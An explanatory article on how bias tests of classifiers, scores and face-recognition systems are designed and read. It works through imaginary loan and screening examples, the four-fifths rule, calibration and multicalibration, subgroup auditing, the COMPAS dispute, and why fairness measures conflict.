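# Testing algorithms for bias across protected groups

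## What a bias test measures

A bias test measures whether an algorithm that classifies, scores or ranks people treats some groups differently from others, makes more mistakes about them, or gives them worse results. Companies, academics, journalists and public bodies run such tests on software that matches faces, scores borrowers, sorts job applications or transcribes speech.

The Gender Shades study found that three commercial programs for classifying a face as male or female made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall (recounted in Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021, *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*). A test on either of two existing collections of photographs could easily have missed this, because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other. A program that misclassified all of those women and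 nobody else would have been 92.6% accurate on the first collection and 95.6% accurate on the second.

Those two scores measure aggregate accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right across all groups combined. Disaggregated evaluation instead computes the same performance measure separately for each group. This practice began earlier in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report clinical trial results separately by race, gender and age.

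### Protected groups and three kinds of gap

A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic that the law forbids as a basis for discrimination. These characteristics vary by country and area of law. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* names nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity. US credit law covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and also protects people whose income comes from public assistance. An intersectional group, such as Black women, shares two or more characteristics. The UK Act has a section on discrimination based on a combination of two characteristics, but it has never come into force.

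A bias test may look for unequal treatment, unequal error rates, or unequal outcomes. Treatment is unequal when two people alike in every relevant respect get different results because, say, one is a man and the other a woman. Error rates are unequal when the system is wrong about one group more often than another. Outcomes are unequal when one group receives the favourable decision less often, even if the system makes no mistakes.

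A program can pass one bias test and fail another. A loan program that is not given an applicant's sex will treat identical applications the same way, but if it relies heavily on unbroken employment, it may reject a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men. Even a program that made no errors would approve one group less often if a smaller share of that group were going to repay.

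Unequal treatment of like cases is close to what UK law calls direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Unequal outcomes are relevant to indirect discrimination, which arises when a policy that applies to everybody puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies the policy cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* give the example of an employer whose compulsory shift pattern forces out a woman with children to look after. The pattern applies to all staff but disadvantages women, who are more likely to be responsible for childcare, so the employer has to justify it. Neither definition includes error rates. A gap in error rates matters in law because of the disadvantage it causes, so it will usually raise a question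 of indirect discrimination.

The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles employment discrimination, disparate impact at work occurs when a neutral test or selection procedure disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot show that the procedure is job-related and necessary to the business. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and in housing in 2015.

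A bias test can measure the size of a gap between groups, but not whether the gap is unlawful. The same gap in loan approvals could support an indirect discrimination claim in the UK and fail as a disparate-impact claim under the US credit rule. Federal support for disparate impact shrank sharply in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), stated that the federal credit law does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Two non-profit organisations sued in October to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. In employment, the Justice Department announced in June that it considers the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional because, it says, they pressed employers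 to discriminate by race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that this opinion does not change the employment statute or end private or state-law claims. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

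### Reading the numbers: an imaginary loan system

Suppose a lender uses software to predict which applicants will repay. A thousand people apply, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. A "positive" is a prediction that an applicant will repay, and the lender gives a loan to everyone who receives one. Suppose too that the tester somehow knows who would have repaid, including those the lender refused.

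| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive) | 558 | 63 | 621 |
| Approved, would not repay (false positive) | 62 | 7 | 69 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative) | 42 | 37 | 79 |
| Refused, would not repay (true negative) | 138 | 93 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

All the common measures come from these counts.

- Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. For group A it is (558 + 138) / 800, or 87%; for group B, (63 + 93) / 200, or 78%. The aggregate figure is 85.2%.
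- The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome the system predicts, here repayment: 600 of 800 in group A (75%) and 100 of 200 in group B (50%).
- The false positive rate is the share of people who would not repay whom the system approves anyway: 62 of 200 in group A (31%), 7 of 100 in group B (7%).
- The false negative rate is the share of people who would repay whom the system refuses: 42 of 600 in group A (7%), 37 of 100 in group B (37%).
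- Precision is the share of approved people who do repay: 558 of 620 in group A and 63 of 70 in group B, which is 90% in both.
- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision: 620 of 800 in group A (77.5%), 70 of 200 in group B (35%).
- The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For group B it is 35 / 77.5, or 0.45.

The lender sees no sign of a problem in the precision figures, but a creditworthy applicant from group B is about five times as likely to be turned down as one from group A. Which error does the harm depends on what a positive means. Here, a false negative denies a creditworthy applicant a loan. In a police face search, a positive is a match, and a false positive can send officers to an innocent person's door.

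American employers often compare the impact ratio with four-fifths, or 0.8. In an example from EEOC guidance, reproduced by JD Supra, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advance to the next stage of hiring. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5, which is low enough that it could be evidence of discrimination, though not proof. A ratio above 0.8 does not make a procedure lawful either. Raghavan and Kim (2026) stress that the four-fifths rule is not the legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive. They also stress that it is a crude measure, which flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny.

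A low impact ratio alone does not prove that the software is making mistakes. In the loan table, software that made no errors would approve 75% of group A and 50% of group B. The impact ratio would be 0.67, which fails the four-fifths test. The outcome could still be unfair, since the groups may differ in repayment because of past discrimination in jobs or wages.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

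Most systems of this kind produce a score rather than a direct yes or no, and someone chooses a threshold above which the system treats a case as positive. Suppose the loan software gives every applicant a score of 90, 40 or 10, meant as the percentage chance of repayment, and the lender sets the threshold at 50. In group A, 620 people score 90, 80 score 40 and 100 score 10. In group B, the numbers are 70, 80 and 50. Only the people who score 90 get loans, which produces the table above.

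Calibration is the property that a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group. This software has it. Of the people who score 90, 90% repay in group A and 90% in group B. Of those who score 40, 32 out of 80 repay in each group, and of those who score 10, one in ten does. The scores are honest for both groups, and the false negative rates are still 7% and 37%. The reason lies in the middle band: a score of 40 marks applicants about whom the software is unsure, and 40% of group B falls there against 10% of group A. (When base rates differ, calibration and equal error rates generally conflict.)

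If the lender lowers the threshold to 30, people who score 40 also get loans. The software is unchanged, but group A's selection rate rises to 87.5% and group B's to 75%, which moves the impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.86, above four-fifths. The false negative rates fall to 1.7% and 5%, while the false positive rates rise from 31% and 7% to 55% in both groups. Aggregate accuracy drops from 85.2% to 82%, and the number of bad loans rises from 69 to 165. Whether this software passes a bias test therefore depends heavily on a setting that the lender controls and the developer often does not.

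### The parts of a test

Every bias test, however simple, has at least seven parts, and a gap can enter or disappear at any of them.

- The system version. Vendors revise their products, and a result belongs to the version that the tester ran. The companies behind the three Gender Shades programs made changes after the study. Systems also have components. Face-identification software can identify only a face that detection software has already found, so a test that uses only successfully detected faces will miss everyone whom the detector overlooks.
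- The cases, meaning the people and inputs in the test. In face recognition these include the probe image, which is the picture the user submits, and the gallery, the database that the software searches. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light alone hides that gap. The term deployment conditions covers the people, inputs, settings and human procedures that a system meets in actual use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system's makers built or tested it on and the data it meets in use.
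- The group labels. These may come from the people themselves, from official records, or from somebody's guess based on a photograph or a name. Random mistakes in the labels mix the groups together and make a real gap look smaller.
- The true answers. A real lender learns who repays only among the people it approved. The 79 false negatives in the table would be invisible to it, and it could compute precision but not the false negative rate.
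- The measure. A tester who reported only precision for the loan system would find no gap.
- The threshold. Results at 30 are a poor guide to what happens at a lender that uses 50.
- The comparison, which covers both the choice of groups and whatever else differs between them. Comparing men with women, and then Black people with white people, can miss a failure concentrated on Black women. In the other direction, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found more false negatives for Asian faces than for Black or white ones, but noted that the time between the paired photographs also differed between the groups and might explain the result.

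Barocas and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with such extra factors. A tester can draw cases that mirror real use, which is comparatively easy but leaves accidental correlations in place. A tester can hold a factor constant, for example by testing only people without glasses, which removes its influence but hides any gap that appears only when people wear them. Or a tester can vary the factor and report results for each combination of factor and group, which gives the most conclusive answer but needs the most data. Few tests do this. Barocas and colleagues consider most of the well-known evaluations exploratory, meaning that they find gaps worth investigating but were not designed to determine whether group membership itself or something correlated with it causes them.

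What a bias test measures also depends on where it is run. A laboratory test of a face-recognition entry system leaves out the guard who decides whether to accept the system's result. A test on site includes the guard, but it costs more, and outsiders often cannot get permission to run one.

Different kinds of evidence can show different things about bias. Mathematics can establish which fairness measures a system can satisfy at the same time. Benchmark tests run systems on a fixed set of labelled cases and can show how error rates compare on those cases. Tests of a police system in use can show whether a gap persists with real settings, images and officers. Experiments that vary the conditions can identify what widens a gap. A paired-input test changes only a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outputs, which can show whether the signal alters the result. Only records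 of deployed systems can show what happened to actual people. Statistical analysis of small groups can show how far chance might account for a difference. Audits required by law can show what organisations measure and publish under that requirement.

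## How an average hides a gap between groups

A system's overall error rate is an average of the error rates in its groups, weighted by their size. If group 1 makes up a share w₁ of the test cases and has an error rate of e₁, and so on for the other groups, then

overall error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Suppose 90% of the cases come from a group with a 1% error rate and 10% from a group with a 20% error rate. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, so overall accuracy is 97.1%. Someone who sees only the overall accuracy cannot tell this system from one with a 2.9% error rate in both groups.

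### The mix of the test set

The weights come from the test set, so a tester can change the headline figure without touching the software.

| Share of cases from the high-error group | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 97.1% |
| 30% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 89.5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.8%, and a customer whose users were split evenly between the two groups would get 89.5%.

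If the overall error rate is e, a group that makes up a share w of the cases can have an error rate as high as e / w. At 97.1% overall accuracy, a group that makes up a tenth of the cases could have an error rate of 29%.

The weights also affect what developers choose to fix. Cutting the large group's error from 1% to zero would raise accuracy to 98%. To get the same gain from the small group, the developer would have to cut its error from 20% to 11%. A new version with 0.5% error in the large group and 24% in the small one would score 97.15%, slightly better than the original, so a team that chose versions by aggregate accuracy would release it.

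How much each group counts toward an average depends on the measure. The overall false negative rate weights each group by its share of the people who truly have the outcome. In the imaginary loan system, group B made up 20% of the applicants but only 14% of those who would repay, so the overall false negative rate was 11.3% even though group B's was 37%.

Accuracy also averages over people who have the outcome and people who do not, so it mostly reflects performance on the larger class. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a program to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. It classified 87% of the images correctly but found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that never reported one would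 have been about 85% accurate.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Splitting accuracy by group does not always reveal a gap. For example, a screening program for a disease might be tested on 1,000 people from each of two groups, C and D, where half of each group has the disease. If the program wrongly flags 100 healthy people in group C, misses 100 sick people in group D, and makes no other errors, its accuracy is 90% in both groups. But a fifth of the healthy people in group C would face unnecessary follow-up tests, and a fifth of the sick people in group D would go untreated.

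Who is harmed by an error depends on how face recognition is used. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to the US standards institute's face recognition tests, gives several examples. When a stadium searches the crowd for people on a watchlist, a false positive may subject a bystander to wrongful enforcement action, while a false negative lets a listed person in. When a pharmacy checks a customer's face before handing over drugs, a false negative inconveniences the customer, and a false positive allows prescription fraud. Some errors benefit the person being checked. A casino that mistakes a visitor for a big spender may offer free hospitality, and someone who was refused a visa and reapplies under a false name benefits if the search misses the old record.

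On real patients, the X-ray program missed a larger share of enlarged hearts among white patients and raised false alarms more often among Black patients. It found 43% of the enlarged hearts among white patients and 60% among Black patients. Among patients with normal hearts, it raised false alarms for 6% of white patients and 11% of Black patients. Its accuracy was 87% for white patients and 83% for Black patients, which suggests that it worked worse for Black patients but hides the higher rate of missed diagnoses among white patients. Accuracy also depends on how common the condition is in each group. The program was much better at recognising normal hearts than enlarged ones, so a group with more enlarged hearts will tend to have lower accuracy even if both groups have the same error rates.

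### Groups inside groups

A tester who reports the right measure separately by sex and by ethnicity can still miss a gap. For example, a rule might approve every man in ethnic group 1 and every woman in ethnic group 2, and nobody else, in a population with equal numbers in all four combinations. The table gives the selection rates.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
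| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a lender approves every man in ethnic group 1 and every woman in ethnic group 2, but no one else, and that these four subgroups are the same size. The impact ratio is 1 between men and women and between the two ethnic groups, even though no woman in group 1 and no man in group 2 is approved. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, with Black men and white women as the people approved. They called the problem fairness gerrymandering, which can be deliberate or accidental. Error rates can also hide the gap. If repayment is unrelated to sex or ethnicity, the false positive rate is 50% for men, for women and for each ethnic group.

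The obvious remedy is to check every combination of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For each yes-or-no characteristic, a subgroup can include only people with a yes, only people with a no, or both. Nine characteristics therefore give nearly 20,000 subgroups, and 18 give more than 387 million.

An auditor cannot demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup. If auditors could define subgroups after seeing the results, they could always group together the people an imperfect system got wrong and report an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore considered only subgroups that a fairly simple rule about protected characteristics can describe, and they gave less weight to small ones. They measured unfairness in selection rates as α × β, where α is the subgroup's share of the population and β is the distance between its selection rate and the overall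 rate. A system passes if α × β does not exceed a chosen limit, γ, for any subgroup.

Each cell in the table has a quarter of the population and a selection rate 50 points from the average, so its unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. A subgroup with 1% of the population and the same 50-point gap would score only 0.005, the same as half the population with a one-point gap. Weighting by group size makes statistical sense because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable, but it means a system can pass even when a very small group has a very large gap.

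Checking all these subgroups is also computationally hard. Suppose a program approves half of all applicants. An auditor who sees only each applicant's protected characteristics and the program's decision looks for a simple rule that predicts the decision from those characteristics. If every subgroup has a 50% approval rate, no rule will predict better than a coin toss. If some rule does, the approval rate differs from 50% among the people it picks out or among those it leaves out. In the table above, the rule "approved if a man in group 1" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly and identifies one of the unfair cells.

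Finding an unfair subgroup is therefore equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a simple rule that predicts better than chance when a perfect rule may not exist. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can do this efficiently on every dataset, even if the rules are as simple as "Black and female and over 60".

That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary methods often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues tried linear regression as the auditor on records of 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes that mostly described racial make-up. They wanted to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. In each round, one part of the procedure fitted a classifier, and the other searched for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap in false positives and added a penalty for it. After several thousand rounds, the resulting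 classifiers ranged from one with about 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with about 21% error and no unfairness. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given about 30% error. Here "no unfairness" means none that linear regression could find, and the team measured it on the training data.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same researchers tested the method on four real datasets. Classifiers they trained to be fair on each protected characteristic separately were still substantially unfair to subgroups, so fairness gerrymandering can evidently happen without anyone intending it.

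### Multicalibration and hidden subgroups

Calibration, like a selection rate, can hide errors that cancel out in an average. Suppose 70% of men in group 1 and women in group 2 repay their loans, against 30% of everyone else, and a lender gives every applicant a score of 50. The scores are calibrated for men, for women, for group 1 and for group 2, because half of each repays. But they are 20 points too low for men in group 1 and women in group 2, and 20 points too high for everyone else.

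Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. Scores must be approximately calibrated in every large enough subgroup that a chosen class of simple rules can identify, including overlapping subgroups. The rules don't have to mention a protected characteristic. For example, if steady rent payments distinguish the creditworthy members of a poor community, a lender cannot give everyone in it the community's average score.

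Roughly, the method searches for a subgroup and a range of scores where the predictions are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this correction can be applied to any existing predictor without increasing its squared error. In the worst case, the search is as hard as the audit that Kearns and colleagues studied. Multicalibrated scores can still produce unequal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

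Companies were slow to adopt the idea. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the need to define every group by hand, the computation required, and the risk of making predictions worse. In the paper's method, developed at Meta, an engineer names only the relevant features, such as age and country, and decision trees search for groups whose predictions are off. The process stops when another round no longer improves predictions on data the team has set aside.

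Meta uses the method on hundreds of models. In a comparison of more than 120 of them, it improved log loss, a standard measure of the quality of probability estimates, on 88.7%. This is good evidence that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence about fairness, because log loss is averaged over everybody. The team did find better calibration within groups on public benchmark datasets.

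All these methods depend on somebody recording the relevant characteristics. Bissoto and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to sort the X-rays into 15 subgroups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these subgroups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by the patient and image records. In a subgroup made up largely of men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, higher than the overall figure, but the program found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts.

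Some of that spread arises because the algorithm used the program's own predictions to form the subgroups. One subgroup consisted almost entirely of images that the program had flagged, so it had many false positives. The subgroups also corresponded more closely to the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices than to protected characteristics. The method can find failures that nobody thought to look for, but a human still has to work out who is in each subgroup and why the program fails there.

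### One threshold on shifted scores

Face recognition software scores the similarity of two photographs, and operators generally apply one threshold to everyone because the system usually can't adjust to the person in the probe image. If one group's scores run higher than another's, the shared threshold will affect the groups differently.

Imagine that the scores form bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points and that the operator sets the threshold at 60.

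| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, two different people | 20 | 30 |
| Average score, same person twice | 80 | 90 |
| False positives | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 740 |
| False negatives | 2.3% | 0.13% |

In both groups, the averages for the two kinds of pair are 60 points apart, so the software separates the pairs equally well. But group B has 43 times as many false positives per comparison and about a seventeenth as many false negatives.

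The ratio is large because the errors are rare. A bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end, so the same ten-point shift produces a larger ratio at a stricter threshold. At a threshold of 40, the false positive rates would be 2.3% and 16%, a ratio of only 7.

Group B's higher false match rate barely changes the software's average accuracy. In a million comparisons of different people, 900,000 from group A and 100,000 from group B, the software would make about 29 false matches in group A and 135 in group B. It would be right about 99.984% of the time, only about a hundredth of a percentage point below the 99.997% it would score if all the pairs came from group A. Yet group B would account for more than four-fifths of the false matches, with only a tenth of the comparisons.

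*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that every program tested gave higher similarity scores to pairs of African-American faces than to pairs of Caucasian faces, both when the photos showed the same person and when they showed different people. At a shared threshold, this generally means more false positives and fewer false negatives for African-American faces.

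The X-ray results fit the same pattern. The program ranked patients about equally well in both groups. The chance that a randomly chosen enlarged heart scored above a randomly chosen normal one was 85% for white patients and 86% for Black patients. The program had a higher detection rate and a higher false alarm rate for Black patients, as one would expect if their scores were generally higher.

A shift in scores can sometimes raise both kinds of error for the same group. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that, with a program called ArcFace, photographs of two different women scored higher than photographs of two different men, while two photographs of the same woman scored lower than two of the same man. Women therefore had more errors of both kinds, and changing the threshold for them could reduce one kind only by increasing the other.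 NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation of a group in the training images as one possible cause of shifted scores, and notes that the resulting false positives occur even with good photographs.

Even a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 can produce many false matches, because a search compares the probe image with everyone in the gallery. In an example from NIST, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The chance of a false match is 1 in 100,000 for two women, 1 in 10 million for two men, and zero for a man and a woman. If police searched for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who were not in the gallery, about 180 of the women and 8 of the men would be falsely matched. Women would have most of the false matches even though they are a minority of the gallery. This calculation assumes that the software compares the probe with each gallery image independently, which some programs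 do not.

NIST advises operators to choose a threshold that limits false positives in the worst-affected group. In the imaginary example, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 would lower group B's false positive rate to 1 in 31,600, but it would also raise group A's false negative rate from 2.3% to 16%. A police force worried about wrongful stops might accept that higher false negative rate, but an airport trying to board passengers would be much less likely to.

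### Averages, worst groups and ratios

The average is still worth reporting. It predicts the total number of errors an operator will have to handle, provided the users resemble the test set. Better overall accuracy may also mean smaller gaps between groups, because the most accurate programs make many fewer errors. NIST made this argument in its 2019 report on demographic effects, whose summary Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces.

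Two other common figures are the error rate of the worst-off group and the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists both kinds among the measures evaluators use. These figures can rank the same systems very differently. In each system below, 90% of cases come from the large group.

| | Error, large group | Error, small group | Overall error | Worst-group error | Ratio |
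|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 20% | 20 |
| System Y | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| System Z | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% | 2% | 20 |

System Y has a perfect ratio, but both groups would be better off with Z. Z and X have the same ratio, although X makes ten times as many errors in each group. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, one difficulty for NIST was how to avoid making a program with very low but unequal error rates look worse than one that is less accurate for everybody.

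The ratio picks up gaps in rare errors, which an average or a simple difference makes look trivial. NIST's preferred version divides the highest group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which is the nth root of the product of the n rates. If four groups have false positive rates of 1, 1, 1 and 100 in a million, the ordinary mean is 25.75 and the worst rate is 3.9 times the mean. With four groups that figure can never exceed 4, because the worst group's rate also raises the mean. The geometric mean is only 3.2, which gives a ratio of about 32. However, if any group has no errors in the test, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

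Worst-group error measures how badly the system performs for the group it serves worst. Unlike a ratio between groups, it cannot improve merely because another group's results get worse. But it ignores how many people are in the worst-off group and any change in the other groups' results. A high worst-group error also does not show that a better system is possible. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose data differ.

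Worst-group figures and ratios also depend on which groups the tester lists. Under the rule that approves only men in group 1 and women in group 2, the lowest selection rate is 50% if the tester lists men, women, group 1 and group 2, but zero if the tester lists the four combinations of sex and group.

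## Why fairness measures conflict, and when equal error rates mislead

Two people can test the same system on the same data, calculate everything correctly, and still disagree about whether it is biased. The best-known example is the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a product of the American company Northpointe, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them with later criminal records, and published its method and counts in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although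 arrests are an imperfect record of who commits crimes.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, it gave low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

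Northpointe replied that a fair score is equally predictive for both groups. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the same data and found that precision was roughly equal at the threshold ProPublica used and at higher ones. The scores were also approximately calibrated by race.

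Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same false positives, 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants, by different totals. Those false positives were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white defendants who did not. They were also 37% of the Black defendants COMPAS flagged and 41% of the white defendants it flagged, which is slightly worse for white defendants.

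Some critics thought the threshold of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a substantial gap in error rates there too. The way ProPublica assembled its data was a more serious problem. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake over cut-off dates left too many reoffenders in the sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people who did not reoffend or only among people who did. Precision depends on both groups, so if the error rates stayed the same, the correction would lower overall precision from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the precision figures that Northpointe's side relied on are too high.

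### Why the measures could not all agree

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was no accident. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the precision, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The system correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the system flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

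FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose precision is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each.

- With a base rate of 50%, 500 people will reoffend and the software flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of all its flags, so it also flags 150 people who will not reoffend. The false positive rate is 150 / 500, or 30%.
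- With a base rate of 30%, 300 people will reoffend and the software flags 210 of them, along with 90 who will not. The false positive rate is 90 / 700, or about 13%.

A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30% by wrongly flagging 210 people instead of 90, but then only half the flags in that group would be correct. Or the developer could keep precision at 0.7 and cut the first group's false positive rate to 13%, but the algorithm would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders.

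In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the Black rate of 45%. The formula does not determine the exact gap, though. The actual white rate was 23%, partly because COMPAS missed so many white reoffenders.

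Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anybody sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

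No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Scores here run from 0 to 1. In each group, p is the base rate, y is the average score of people who have the outcome, and x is the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

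The imaginary loan system shows the conflict because its scores are calibrated, yet people who would repay score 86 on average in group A and 70 in group B. If the base rates were equal, a system could satisfy all three conditions, but it may still fail to. Giving everybody the same score would satisfy them, but the scores would be useless for telling people apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as software. The conflict is smaller when base rates are similar. In the example above, base rates of 50% and 48% would give false positive rates of 30% and about 28%.

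### The spread of risk within a group

The theorems don't determine which measure to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that equal error rates are a poor goal because error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the system treats people.

In a hypothetical example, groups E and F each have 1,000 people and a 40% base rate of reoffending. An accurate system flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. In group E, everyone's risk is 40%, so the system flags nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In group F, half the people have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 60%. The system flags the 500 higher-risk people, 200 of whom will not reoffend. Group F has 600 people who will not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 200 / 600, or 33%. The rates differ even though the system applies the same threshold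 to everyone and its scores are accurate for both groups.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone depends on how they treat people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, but an error rate also averages over people far from it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward County data to show how equalising error rates might do harm. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and supposed that a court should detain anyone above 25%. Their model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, but 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violence, so a single threshold produced a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Equalising the rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper reverses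 these figures, but its explanation that white defendants would face too strict a threshold fits only this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the victims of the resulting crimes would often live in the same communities as the people released.

Making a system worse can also equalise error rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together, the false positive rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than chance. A change in policing can have a similar effect. If officers start arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts release them before trial, the number of Black defendants who do not reoffend goes up while the number wrongly detained stays the same,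 so the false positive rate falls even though Black residents are worse off.

A later version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), gives a medical example in which the patient and the decision-maker have the same interests. Suppose doctors offer a diabetes test to everyone with at least a 1.5% chance of having the disease. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%), and Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that doctors following this rule would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. Doctors could test an equal share of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But some Asian Americans would then miss a test they should have, and some white Americans would have a test they didn't need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues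 prove that this conflict arises for almost every pair of risk distributions.

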